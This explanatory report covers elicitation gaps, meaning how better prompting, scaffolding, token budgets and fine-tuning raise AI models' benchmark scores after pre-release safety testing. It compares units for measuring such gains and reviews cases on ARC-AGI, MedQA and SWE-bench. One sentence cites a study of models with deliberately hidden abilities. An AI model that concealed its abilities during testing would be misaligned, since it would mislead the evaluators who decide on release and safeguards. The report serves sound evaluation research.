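# How much AI models gain after release from better prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning

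## What an elicitation gap is

An AI model's test score depends partly on how the testers run it, including what instructions they write, what software they connect to it and how long they let it work. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability on a task. Testers have limited time for this, and people who use a model after its release have often gotten better results than the testers did. The difference between the two results is the *elicitation gap*. It matters for AI safety because companies and governments rely on test scores when they decide whether to release a model and which protections to add.

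OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a clear example. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test software and 38.3% after OpenAI's researchers changed two settings. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. The researchers kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, the model also wrote only about a sixth as much text.

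OpenAI has an interest in the higher number. But ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, later found the same kind of difference in its own tests of another OpenAI model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting scores 62.7% with the standard software and 98.6% with software that preserves reasoning and summarises long histories.

### Pre-release evaluation and its methods

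A pre-release evaluation is a set of tests run on a model before the public can use it. Developers run their own, and so do outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that looks for abilities such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Testers have little time, while users after release have as long as the model stays available. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the tiers of testing it worked towards in its first year: automated tests that take a few days to run, a standard tier with some manual work that takes one to two weeks, and an intensive tier that takes several weeks. AISI also thought the science was too new for such tests to certify a model as safe.

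Testers can raise a score in several ways. The simplest is to change the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, for instance by adding a few solved examples. They can also give the model tools, which are programs it can call, such as a web browser or a Python interpreter. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it is called. Both settings that OpenAI changed were part of the scaffold. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write on one task, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fine-tuning is further training on a small and usually specialised set of data. It changes the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, while the other methods do not.

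### The gap depends on who, with what, and when

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, observe that developers are moving away from asking what a model is capable of. The question that replaces it is "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" That question has three blanks in it, and the definition of the gap needs the same three. Let S₀ be the score at a given evaluation. Let S(a, b, t) be the best score that actor *a* could reach on the same benchmark, starting from the same model, with budget *b*, by time *t* after release. Then the gap is

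G(a, b, t) = S(a, b, t) − S₀.

G has no value until *a*, *b* and *t* are specified. Astra's results give different gaps for the same weights and games, depending on the set-up. Suppose the testers had used the standard software at maximum reasoning and recorded 62.7%. The gap would be zero for a user limited to the same set-up, and 35.9 percentage points for a user who had OpenAI's own memory features and kept the same reasoning setting. If the testers had used the "low" reasoning setting instead, they would have recorded 17.5%, and a user with the memory features at that setting would have scored 98.0%, a gap of 80.5 points. The gap can also be negative, since a novice with a vague prompt may well get less out of a model than professional testers did.

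The elicitation gap depends on an actor's resources as well as their skill. AISI distinguishes malicious users by their technical ability, their knowledge of the field in question and their access to computing power. When the concern is misuse by inexperienced people, it suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. Other actors have assets that ordinary testers lack, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities or data on non-public pathogens. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement "asset gain". A developer cannot measure that part of the gap without the assets, so any figure for it would be close to a guess.

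The best score an actor can reach cannot fall over time if the model stays available and unchanged and the budget still buys as much, because the actor can always reuse an earlier method. How fast that score rises is an empirical question. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that tests elicitation techniques on models with deliberately hidden abilities, people have drawn out latent capabilities "sometimes long after initial release".

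### Four reasons for a higher score later

A second score can exceed the first because someone fixed a fault in the first test. Such faults are common enough to have their own section in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. Models misread instructions, put a correct answer in a format that the scoring program rejects, or refuse in ways that are easy to miss. The company hosting the model may also run it in a degraded state, for example with weights rounded to save memory. An average score doesn't reveal these faults, so the guide advises testers to read transcripts of failed runs and compare a few early results with published ones.

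Whether ARC-AGI-3's official software had a fault in this sense depends on what the score is meant to measure. ARC Prize kept the software minimal so that models from different companies would face identical conditions, and it now reports results from both kinds of software. The low score is legitimate as a comparison between companies, but it badly underestimates what a customer can get from the model, because OpenAI's own products retain reasoning and summarise long histories by default.

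New techniques are another cause. After a model's release, someone may find a better prompting method or scaffold, which the model's users can adopt at once. AISI listed the release of new agent frameworks among the events that might justify retesting a model. A new technique can greatly improve a weak model's performance. Goemans and colleagues cite a method called recursive self-aggregation, with which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

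That method also uses more computation per answer, which itself raises scores. Even with an old technique, a model with a larger token budget can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. Testers sometimes cap the budget. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI says it limits one set of cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each to keep results comparable over time, and that this limit understates what the models can do. In separate, harder cyber tests, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably still improve with more.

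The remaining cause differs from the others because the developer changes the weights but keeps the name. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who followed only the product name would have seen one model improve sharply within weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, attributes some of the public disagreement over Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to this change. Some benchmark results came from the early version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others came from the much stronger April version.

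A gain from new weights is not part of the elicitation gap, because earlier testers evaluated a different model and the gain doesn't show that they underestimated it. A new checkpoint needs a new evaluation, whereas a wide elicitation gap is a reason to doubt the evaluation already done. Fine-tuning by a user is a borderline case because it also produces new weights. It counts towards the gap if the stated actor could do it to the released model within the stated budget, though people dispute whether such training reveals an ability or creates one.

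Only a same-weights comparison, which tests one unchanged model on one unchanged benchmark, isolates what elicitation contributed. A comparison that also changes the model can show a large gap, but that gap doesn't measure elicitation alone. When Astra came out, press reports, including one from TNW, compared its 99.9%, its best result with the memory features, with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard software, so the comparison changed both the model and the scaffold.

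### What "compute-free" means

Some people call these gains "compute-free", which is right only in that nobody has to repeat the large training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed what they called post-training enhancements and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They estimated each enhancement's cost and its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much.

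The one-time computation for fine-tuning was typically less than 1% of that used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing cost of training GPT-4, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000.

The cost per use varied far more. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, cost no more to run than before fine-tuning. Asking a model to reason step by step made an answer about ten times as expensive. Generating 100 candidate solutions and having a verifier (a model trained to rate them) pick the best cost about 200 times as much as a single answer. These figures date from 2023 and leave out human labour, but they show why the term "compute-free" is misleading. A hundredfold increase may be unaffordable for a company that answers millions of questions a day but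 acceptable to someone who needs one working cyberattack. Better elicitation sometimes saves money. Astra's run at maximum reasoning cost $26,098 with the standard software and $17,332 with the memory features.

### Reachable ability and the limits a test creates

Because these methods are cheap, far more people could improve a released model than could train one. Davidson and colleagues argue that release decisions may need to consider what future enhancements could unlock as well as what the model can do now, perhaps with a "safety buffer" that triggers protections early. Goemans and colleagues add that once people know how to build a scaffold, that knowledge spreads freely, and that developers cannot foresee every use of their models. A release decision based on today's score therefore has to remain sound when people use methods the testers never tried.

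Goemans and colleagues consider the reasonable objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and that well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. One example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that found a previously unknown software flaw with the help of a code browser and a debugger. They answer that cheap enhancements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the highest level stays the same. They seem right, but their answer also accepts that elicitation has limits. If testers could always appeal to what someone might someday get out of a model, a low score would never count as evidence. Testers can estimate reachable ability only if they fix the actor, the budget and the time.

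The estimate then depends on why a model failed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives two explanations for a score that stops rising when the model gets more computation, and both produce the same flat curve. The limit may be real, because some kinds of task respond little to extra computation and long attempts can even make performance worse. Or the test may have imposed the limit through a tight budget, a cap on the number of turns, a timeout, poor management of the model's memory or too few chances to correct an answer.

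To tell whether a limit comes from the model or the test, testers have to relax the suspected constraint and run the test again. McFadyen and colleagues did this on a large scale, with up to 30 million tokens per attempt in their main experiment, summaries of earlier work when the record grew long, and as many as 999 submissions. They told the model whether each answer was correct in half the runs, and only that its answer had been saved in the rest. Even so, they describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. One successful rerun proves that the earlier limit came from the test, but even many failed reruns can't rule that out, because the testers may have relaxed the wrong constraint.

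### How AISI tries to close the gap

In its early lessons, AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit what a well-motivated actor might. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, is a later attempt to make the work more systematic, and summarises a checklist for the institute's own researchers. Before they start, the researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They then look for egregious failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues do not repeat unsuccessful experiments.

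Trying many set-ups carries a risk in the other direction. If researchers keep adjusting a prompt until it does well on particular questions, the final score partly reflects those questions, and they overestimate the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guide refers to AISI's protocol for the remedy, a three-way split of the test items, and suggests as a starting point:

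- two to five items for open-ended exploration;
- 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a tester with a very large set of items can tune on a smaller share.

AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Its checklist should catch many faults in a test, and a tester with enough money can raise the token budget, but neither can show what a model could do with a technique invented six months after its release.

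## How a gain in score is turned into a comparable number

A gain of ten percentage points can be large or small depending on the starting score. A model that goes from 85% to 95% on a benchmark makes two thirds fewer errors, while one that goes from 2% to 12% succeeds six times as often. To compare elicitation gains across models and benchmarks, researchers have to convert them to a common unit. They use at least six units, and two of them can rank the same pair of gains in opposite orders.

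### Points, errors and odds

Pimpale and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 33% on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. The difference is 29.2 percentage points. Measuring the gain in points requires no assumptions and shows how many more tasks in a hundred the model will finish. But a model that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, so points understate gains near the top of the scale.

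Relative error reduction corrects for this by dividing the gain by the share of tasks the model used to fail, which here gives 29.2/67, or 44%. However, it understates gains at the bottom of the scale. A model that improves from 1% to 2% on a dangerous task has doubled its success rate but removed only 1% of its errors.

A log-odds shift treats both ends alike. If p is the success rate, the odds of success are p/(1−p), and the shift is the change in their natural logarithm:

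ln(0.622/0.378) − ln(0.33/0.67) = 0.50 − (−0.71) ≈ 1.2.

The odds of success grew by a factor of about 3.3. The same shift would take a model from 5% to 15%, or from 90% to about 97%. The unit assumes that an equal improvement in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the starting score. This is only roughly true of real benchmarks because their tasks vary in difficulty.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Error reduction | Log-odds shift |
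|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1% | 0.70 |
| 5% to 15% | 10 | 11% | 1.21 |
| 33% to 62.2% | 29.2 | 44% | 1.21 |
| 90% to 96.8% | 6.8 | 68% | 1.21 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 90% | 2.31 |
| 99% to 100% | 1 | 100% | infinite |

Log-odds rise without limit as a score approaches 100%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, solving 99 instead of 98 adds 0.70, more than half of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, and solving the last task adds an infinite amount. One lucky run or one task with a wrong answer key can therefore decide the result. The same problem occurs near zero, where a model's first success is also an infinite gain. Statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to the counts to keep the number finite, but the result then depends on the size of the benchmark, with a perfect score coming out at 5.3 on 100 tasks and 7.6 on 1,000. Comparisons between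 10% and 90% are much safer, because one task in a hundred changes the log-odds by about 0.11 at most.

### Time horizon and price

A time horizon replaces the score with a length of time. Testers record how long skilled people need for each task, then find the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. They can convert a log-odds shift into a longer horizon if they know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6. A shift of 1.2 on tasks of every length would then double the horizon twice, such as from one hour to four.

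METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds by time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, ran the same models in two companies' coding products and in the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe. Claude Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in every scaffold, and GPT-5 had 16 million. The commercial products might need more tokens, so the researcher also plotted the scores at smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. A time horizon, like a score, applies only to the token budget at which it was measured.

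Price at a fixed score is the money or number of tokens needed to reach a given result. Scaffolds with similar scores can differ widely on this measure. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models on 50 tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark, using three open-source scaffolds. For either model, the choice of scaffold changed the success rate by at most 8 points, and nearly all the differences were small enough to be chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that efficiency differed between scaffolds by a factor of up to 100 on one benchmark. In their data, the scaffold explained more of the variation in price for performance than the model did.

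McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish performance as a curve against the computation used. The vertical distance between two curves is the gain in points for a fixed amount of computation, and the horizontal distance is the computation saved at a fixed score. They also note that the high-computation end of a curve is relevant to well-resourced actors, and the low end to misuse by people with little money.

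### Training compute as a common currency

None of these units says how a better prompt on a maths test compares with a web browser on a quiz. The compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues expresses both in training compute, which is possible because larger training runs raise scores on most benchmarks in a fairly regular way. They define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement. The training has to be compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller amount of compute could have reached p.
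2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The unit is convenient for regulators who already set thresholds in training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that they could allow for future enhancements by adding a safety buffer measured in "equivalent pre-training compute". With a tenfold buffer, a rule meant for models trained with 10²⁶ operations would apply from 10²⁵.

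Davidson's team could not run these experiments, so they searched published papers for cases where a small enhanced model had beaten a larger plain one. Toolformer, the model fine-tuned to use tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many, yet Toolformer outscored it on factual, mathematical and date-related questions. A plain model would have to be bigger than GPT-3 to match Toolformer, so the gain is more than 20. How much more is unknown, because the paper included no larger model for comparison. Many of the values in the review are lower bounds for this reason.

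These estimates are not strict lower bounds, though. Where a paper offered several suitable pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the pair with the highest ratio. And if the larger model's developers had trained it inefficiently, a small model could beat it too easily. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem with PaLM-540B, a Google model that was trained on too little data for its size.

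When no small model had won outright, they could sometimes fit a line through the scores of plain models and read off the compute. Their treatment of process supervision shows the arithmetic. Earlier verifiers, the models that rate candidate solutions, had learned only whether the final answer was right, so a lucky answer with faulty reasoning counted as correct. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of the reasoning instead, which raised the score on a maths benchmark by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute had scored 72% against a smaller model's 52%. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, those 20 points are worth a factor of 200, and 8 points are worth

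200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8.

It is a coincidence that 8 points gives a factor of 8. Four points would give 2.9, and twelve would give 24. Using a straight line adds little error here because the scores lie near the middle of the scale. If the 8 points start from 52%, an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two scores gives a factor of about 7.

### What the 2023 review found

Davidson and colleagues found little earlier work that assessed several enhancements together, and their estimate appears to be the first systematic one. The table gives the main results for each of their five types of enhancement. One-off cost is the compute used for fine-tuning as a share of the compute used in the original training. Running cost is the cost of an answer as a multiple of its cost before the enhancement.

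| Type and method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools: WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser | over 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Tools: retrieval of similar text | over 43 on one dataset, less on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Prompting: a few solved examples | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, less on others | none | 5 to 50 |
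| Prompting: step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding: LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Choosing solutions: a verifier rates 100 candidates | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Choosing solutions: process supervision, compared with an older verifier | about 8 on a maths benchmark | about 0.001% | 1 |
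| Choosing solutions: AlphaCode's selection methods | about 6 on a coding benchmark | about 0.45% | under 2 |
| Data: fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | about 10% | 1 |
| Data: learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Data: InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

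Most of the gains exceed 5 and some exceed 20. Davidson and colleagues put the typical range at 5 to 30 in a summary on Epoch AI's website. Fine-tuning usually cost under 1%, but fine-tuning on the cleaned scientific papers cost about 10%. These costs exclude the human marking for process supervision, which covered 800,000 steps and would take over 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

The gain also leaves out the compute needed to run the model, so the table has a separate column for it. Solved examples in the prompt and a verifier with 100 candidates both have a gain of over 26, but the verifier takes far more compute to run. Using more compute to run a model can sometimes substitute for a great deal of training. When AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, generated a million candidate solutions per problem instead of a thousand, its 300-million-parameter version beat a 9-billion-parameter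 version that had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

The figure for InstructGPT is especially suspect because its developers trained it to give answers people prefer, then measured its success by how often human judges preferred its answers. On many standard language benchmarks, it did no better than GPT-3.

### Where the conversion breaks down

The compute-equivalent gain for process supervision depends on how much scaling alone helps. If 200 times as much training compute had added 2 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would equal a 200^(8/2), or 1.6 billion, times increase in compute. A huge compute-equivalent gain may only mean that extra training compute does little to raise scores on that benchmark.

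Something like this happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google researchers fine-tuned on scientific papers with the formulas left intact. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 1,700 from fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 when the model also produced many solutions and submitted the most common answer. On GSM8K, an easier maths benchmark, the gains were 5 and 6. Davidson and colleagues thought the largest figures implausible and attributed them to the straight-line fit. Their main table gives "> 2000" for the combined method on two maths benchmarks, which is still hard to interpret.

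If the larger plain model scores worse than the smaller one, the fit can make a helpful method look harmful. For step-by-step reasoning on a set of maths questions called Aqua, the calculation gives 0.05, which would mean that the method does harm, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

That odd value comes from a second estimate that Davidson and colleagues made for step-by-step reasoning, using data from Lanham and colleagues (2023). The first estimate, based on PaLM models, was about 9 or more on several benchmarks. The second ranged from 1.2 to 2 on the seven benchmarks other than Aqua. Its tasks were less mathematical, and its models had probably been trained on enough data for their size. The estimated gain from a single technique can therefore be ninefold or almost nothing, depending on the experiment.

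Enhancements also tend to be narrow, whereas more training compute improves a model broadly. Toolformer showed no significant gain in translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. Text retrieval barely improved results on two of the four datasets. So a gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

The underlying experiments were also other people's, and researchers who introduce a technique can choose benchmarks that suit it and have more reason to show a comparison with a larger model when their own method wins. For many agents the ratio has no meaning, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run code however much compute went into it. The estimated gain for LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, was about 400, but that figure comes from a line drawn through only two models.

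The size of the original model may matter as well. In a later review of progress in AI software, Epoch AI cites an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The Transformer improved pre-training, but if gains from post-training enhancements also vary with scale, a gain measured on GPT-3 can't be assumed to hold for a much larger model.

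### Averaging and combining the gains

People who assess the risk of a stolen or openly released model would like one figure for the total improvement its users might make. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to produce such a figure for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They describe the result as rough and unfinished, with a lot of guesswork, and they ended up doubting the unit they had used.

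They wanted to estimate the gain on an "average task", a notion they admit is ill-defined. They divided benchmarks into groups such as maths, coding and question answering, and multiplied a method's gain by a fifth if it helped in only one of five groups. WebGPT had a gain of about 20 on question answering, but they judged that it also helped somewhat elsewhere, so they multiplied by 2/5 to get 8. Because a compute-equivalent gain is a multiplier, it would be at least as natural to average the logarithms. That gives 20^(2/5), or about 3.3, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two results.

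Estimating the combined gain from several methods required more guesses. Lifland and colleagues sorted the types of enhancement by size and gave each smaller gain a smaller exponent, so gains of 100 and 10 would combine as 100 × 10^0.6, or about 400. They chose 0.6 by judgement and a few spot checks. An exponent of 0.3 would give 200, and full multiplication would give 1,000. In the one combination they could check, LATS had a gain of about 400 on HotpotQA and the simpler ReAct agent about 4, and the two together reached about 1,850, slightly more than the product. This surprised them because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. Davidson's team suspected diminishing returns but found few papers that reported results for methods both separately and together.

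Returns must diminish eventually. Lifland and colleagues point out that practically no set of enhancements would make GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They also call the published values only a "soft lower bound", because papers show a method where it works best. For HumanEval they replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which stays between 0% and 100%. But no curve makes the unit work on a benchmark where larger models do worse, since the gain can then be infinite.

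They advise running experiments on a fixed model and tracking raw performance, especially over long periods. This seems right for judging an elicitation gap. Testers can usually score one model under two set-ups, but they rarely have the family of comparable models, trained at different sizes, that is also needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

### Measurements since 2023

Researchers can measure the gain properly if they control the training. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* added several known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, and worked out how much more compute the model would need to predict text equally well without each one. This method avoids borrowed comparisons, but the study covers training algorithms, and doing the same for the enhancements in the 2023 review would require training many larger models.

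The main update to the 2023 figures is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025. Reasoning models are given extra training to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models and used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three science and maths benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, so the effect was broader than that of many older enhancements.

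The estimate still rests on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It also combines the effects of better training and longer answers. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI tried to separate these effects by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. It found that the new training and the extra thinking time contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean roughly a threefold gain from each. Only the thinking time could count towards an elicitation gap, because a user can switch it on. It made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long.

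The speed at which such gains accumulate is much less certain. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training enhancements improve efficiency threefold each year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses that figure in its account of AI progress. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic gave no reasoning for the estimate. Companies also publish too little about the compute they use after pre-training for outsiders to work out a reliable trend.

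## Models that scored much higher when tested again after release

The most direct evidence about elicitation gaps comes from models that one group tested and another later tested again with a better method. A pair of scores can measure elicitation only if it meets four conditions:

1. Both scores come from the same weights, or from two named models that are nearly the same.
2. Both come from the same version of the benchmark.
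3. Someone has published both scores, with dates.
4. The testers have explained what changed in the method.

A controlled experiment can better isolate the effect of the method. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), for example, compared three scaffolds on five models under fixed conditions. But such an experiment doesn't show how much later users improved on an earlier score.

Eight pairs come close enough to include. The dates are those of publication.

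| Model and benchmark | First score | Later score | Points gained | Log-odds shift | What changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MedQA | 81.4% (March 2023) | 90.2% (November 2023) | 8.8 | 0.74 | Similar solved examples, written reasoning, majority vote | Five long answers per question instead of one letter |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench | 1.31% (May 2024) | 12.47% (May 2024) | 11.2 | 2.37 | Commands for searching and editing code | $1.59 per solved task, up from $0.13 |
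| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (June 2024) | 43% (June 2024) | 38 | 2.66 | Search through candidate programs | 2,048 programs per task |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ARC-AGI-1 | 14% (June 2024) | 53.6% (December 2024) | 39.6 | 1.96 | Evolutionary search | At most $10,000 for the run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 31.6% (July 2025) | 85.7% (July 2025) | 54.1 | 2.56 | Checking and rewriting of proofs | Repeated work on each problem |
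| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% (late 2025) | 54% (late 2025) | 23 | 0.96 | Refinement of answers in a loop | $31 per task, up from $0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% (by May 2026) | 48% (May 2026) | 29 | 1.37 | Parallel lines of work, compulsory reviews, tools | Several lines of work per problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 13.3% (July 2026) | 38.3% (July 2026) | 25 | 1.40 | Reasoning kept, old messages summarised | About a sixth as much text |

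Only the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs clearly have months between the two scores, and in both pairs the weights may have changed. When the weights are known to be unchanged, the same people usually published both scores together. This is probably because developers keep replacing their models, so the original is less likely to still be available the longer someone waits to test it again.

### GPT-4 on medical exam questions

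MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested GPT-4 on its 1,273 US questions soon after the model's release. They deliberately used the simplest prompts possible, showing the model five solved questions picked at random and requiring a single-letter answer. GPT-4 scored 81.4%, or 78.9% without the solved questions. They knew that more complex prompting had helped earlier models a good deal, but left it to future work.

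Eight months after GPT-4's release, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Medprompt. GPT-4 first writes out its reasoning for a set of training questions, and the software discards every question the model got wrong. For each exam question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. The model answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer becomes its final answer.

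With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%. Using 20 examples and 11 answers per question raised this only to 90.6%. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5% with a method that could take 44 calls per question. Medprompt also improved GPT-4's scores on the eight other medical datasets in the study by 1.4 to 12.1 points.

To avoid tuning the method to the test, the researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset and didn't look at it until the end. The average score on these questions was 91.3%, slightly higher than the 90.6% on the rest. The method also helped about as much on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and philosophy, so it was not specific to medicine.

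The two scores in this pair come from different versions of GPT-4, so some unknown part of the 8.8-point gain comes from OpenAI's newer weights. The November paper calls the model GPT-4 throughout. A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported that the original Medprompt had run on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version from November 2023, while the 81.4% came from the first release of GPT-4. The later paper's results table lists the 81.4% under GPT-4 Turbo, and only a footnote assigns it to the older model.

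Two other results suggest that the method still accounted for much of the gain. In the November study, the model scored 83.8% when it answered once and the examples contained reasoning written by medical experts, 6.4 points below its score with full Medprompt. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o went from about 88% with a few solved examples to about 92% with Medprompt, a log-odds shift of roughly 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the original pair. Medprompt also raised the cost of the whole test from about $5 to about $50. The original pair meets the first condition only as a comparison of near-equivalents, and 0.74 is probably too high for the method alone.

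### GPT-4 Turbo on software engineering

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 popular Python packages. A model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on all of them in two ways. In the older set-up, a search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its correction in one go, without seeing any other files or running any code. The model solved 1.31% of the tasks this way. SWE-agent, their scaffold, gave the model commands for finding files, reading them about 100 lines at a time and editing them. It also rejected edits with certain basic errors. With this scaffold, the model solved 12.47%.

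Yang and colleagues name the exact model version, gpt-4-1106-preview, so there is no doubt about which weights they tested. They also designed the scaffold on a separate development set. But they published both scores in the same paper, so this is not a case of later work overturning an outside tester's result. The first score was also very easy to beat. On a smaller set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% in the old set-up, 11% with an ordinary Linux command line and 18% with SWE-agent. Nearly three quarters of the log-odds shift on these tasks came from letting the model work interactively. A tester who had already given it a command line would have seen a log-odds shift of about 0.6 from the scaffold.

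The size of the shift also depends on the starting score. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, solved 3.79% of the full benchmark in the old set-up and 10.46% with SWE-agent, a shift of only 1.09. If GPT-4 Turbo had also started at 3.79%, its shift would have been 1.29 instead of 2.37. So almost half the figure in the table comes from GPT-4 Turbo starting lower than Claude, and the results don't show why it started so much lower.

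### Two models on the ARC puzzles

The first ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, uses puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gave scores for several language models "with minimal prompt engineering". On unpublished puzzles, GPT-4o solved 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14%.

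The same announcement included a score of 43% from Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He had GPT-4o write Python programs that might turn one grid into the other, refine them, and submit the most promising. This suits the puzzles well because a program can be tested on the examples before an answer is submitted. ARC Prize later put the number of programs at 2,048 per puzzle.

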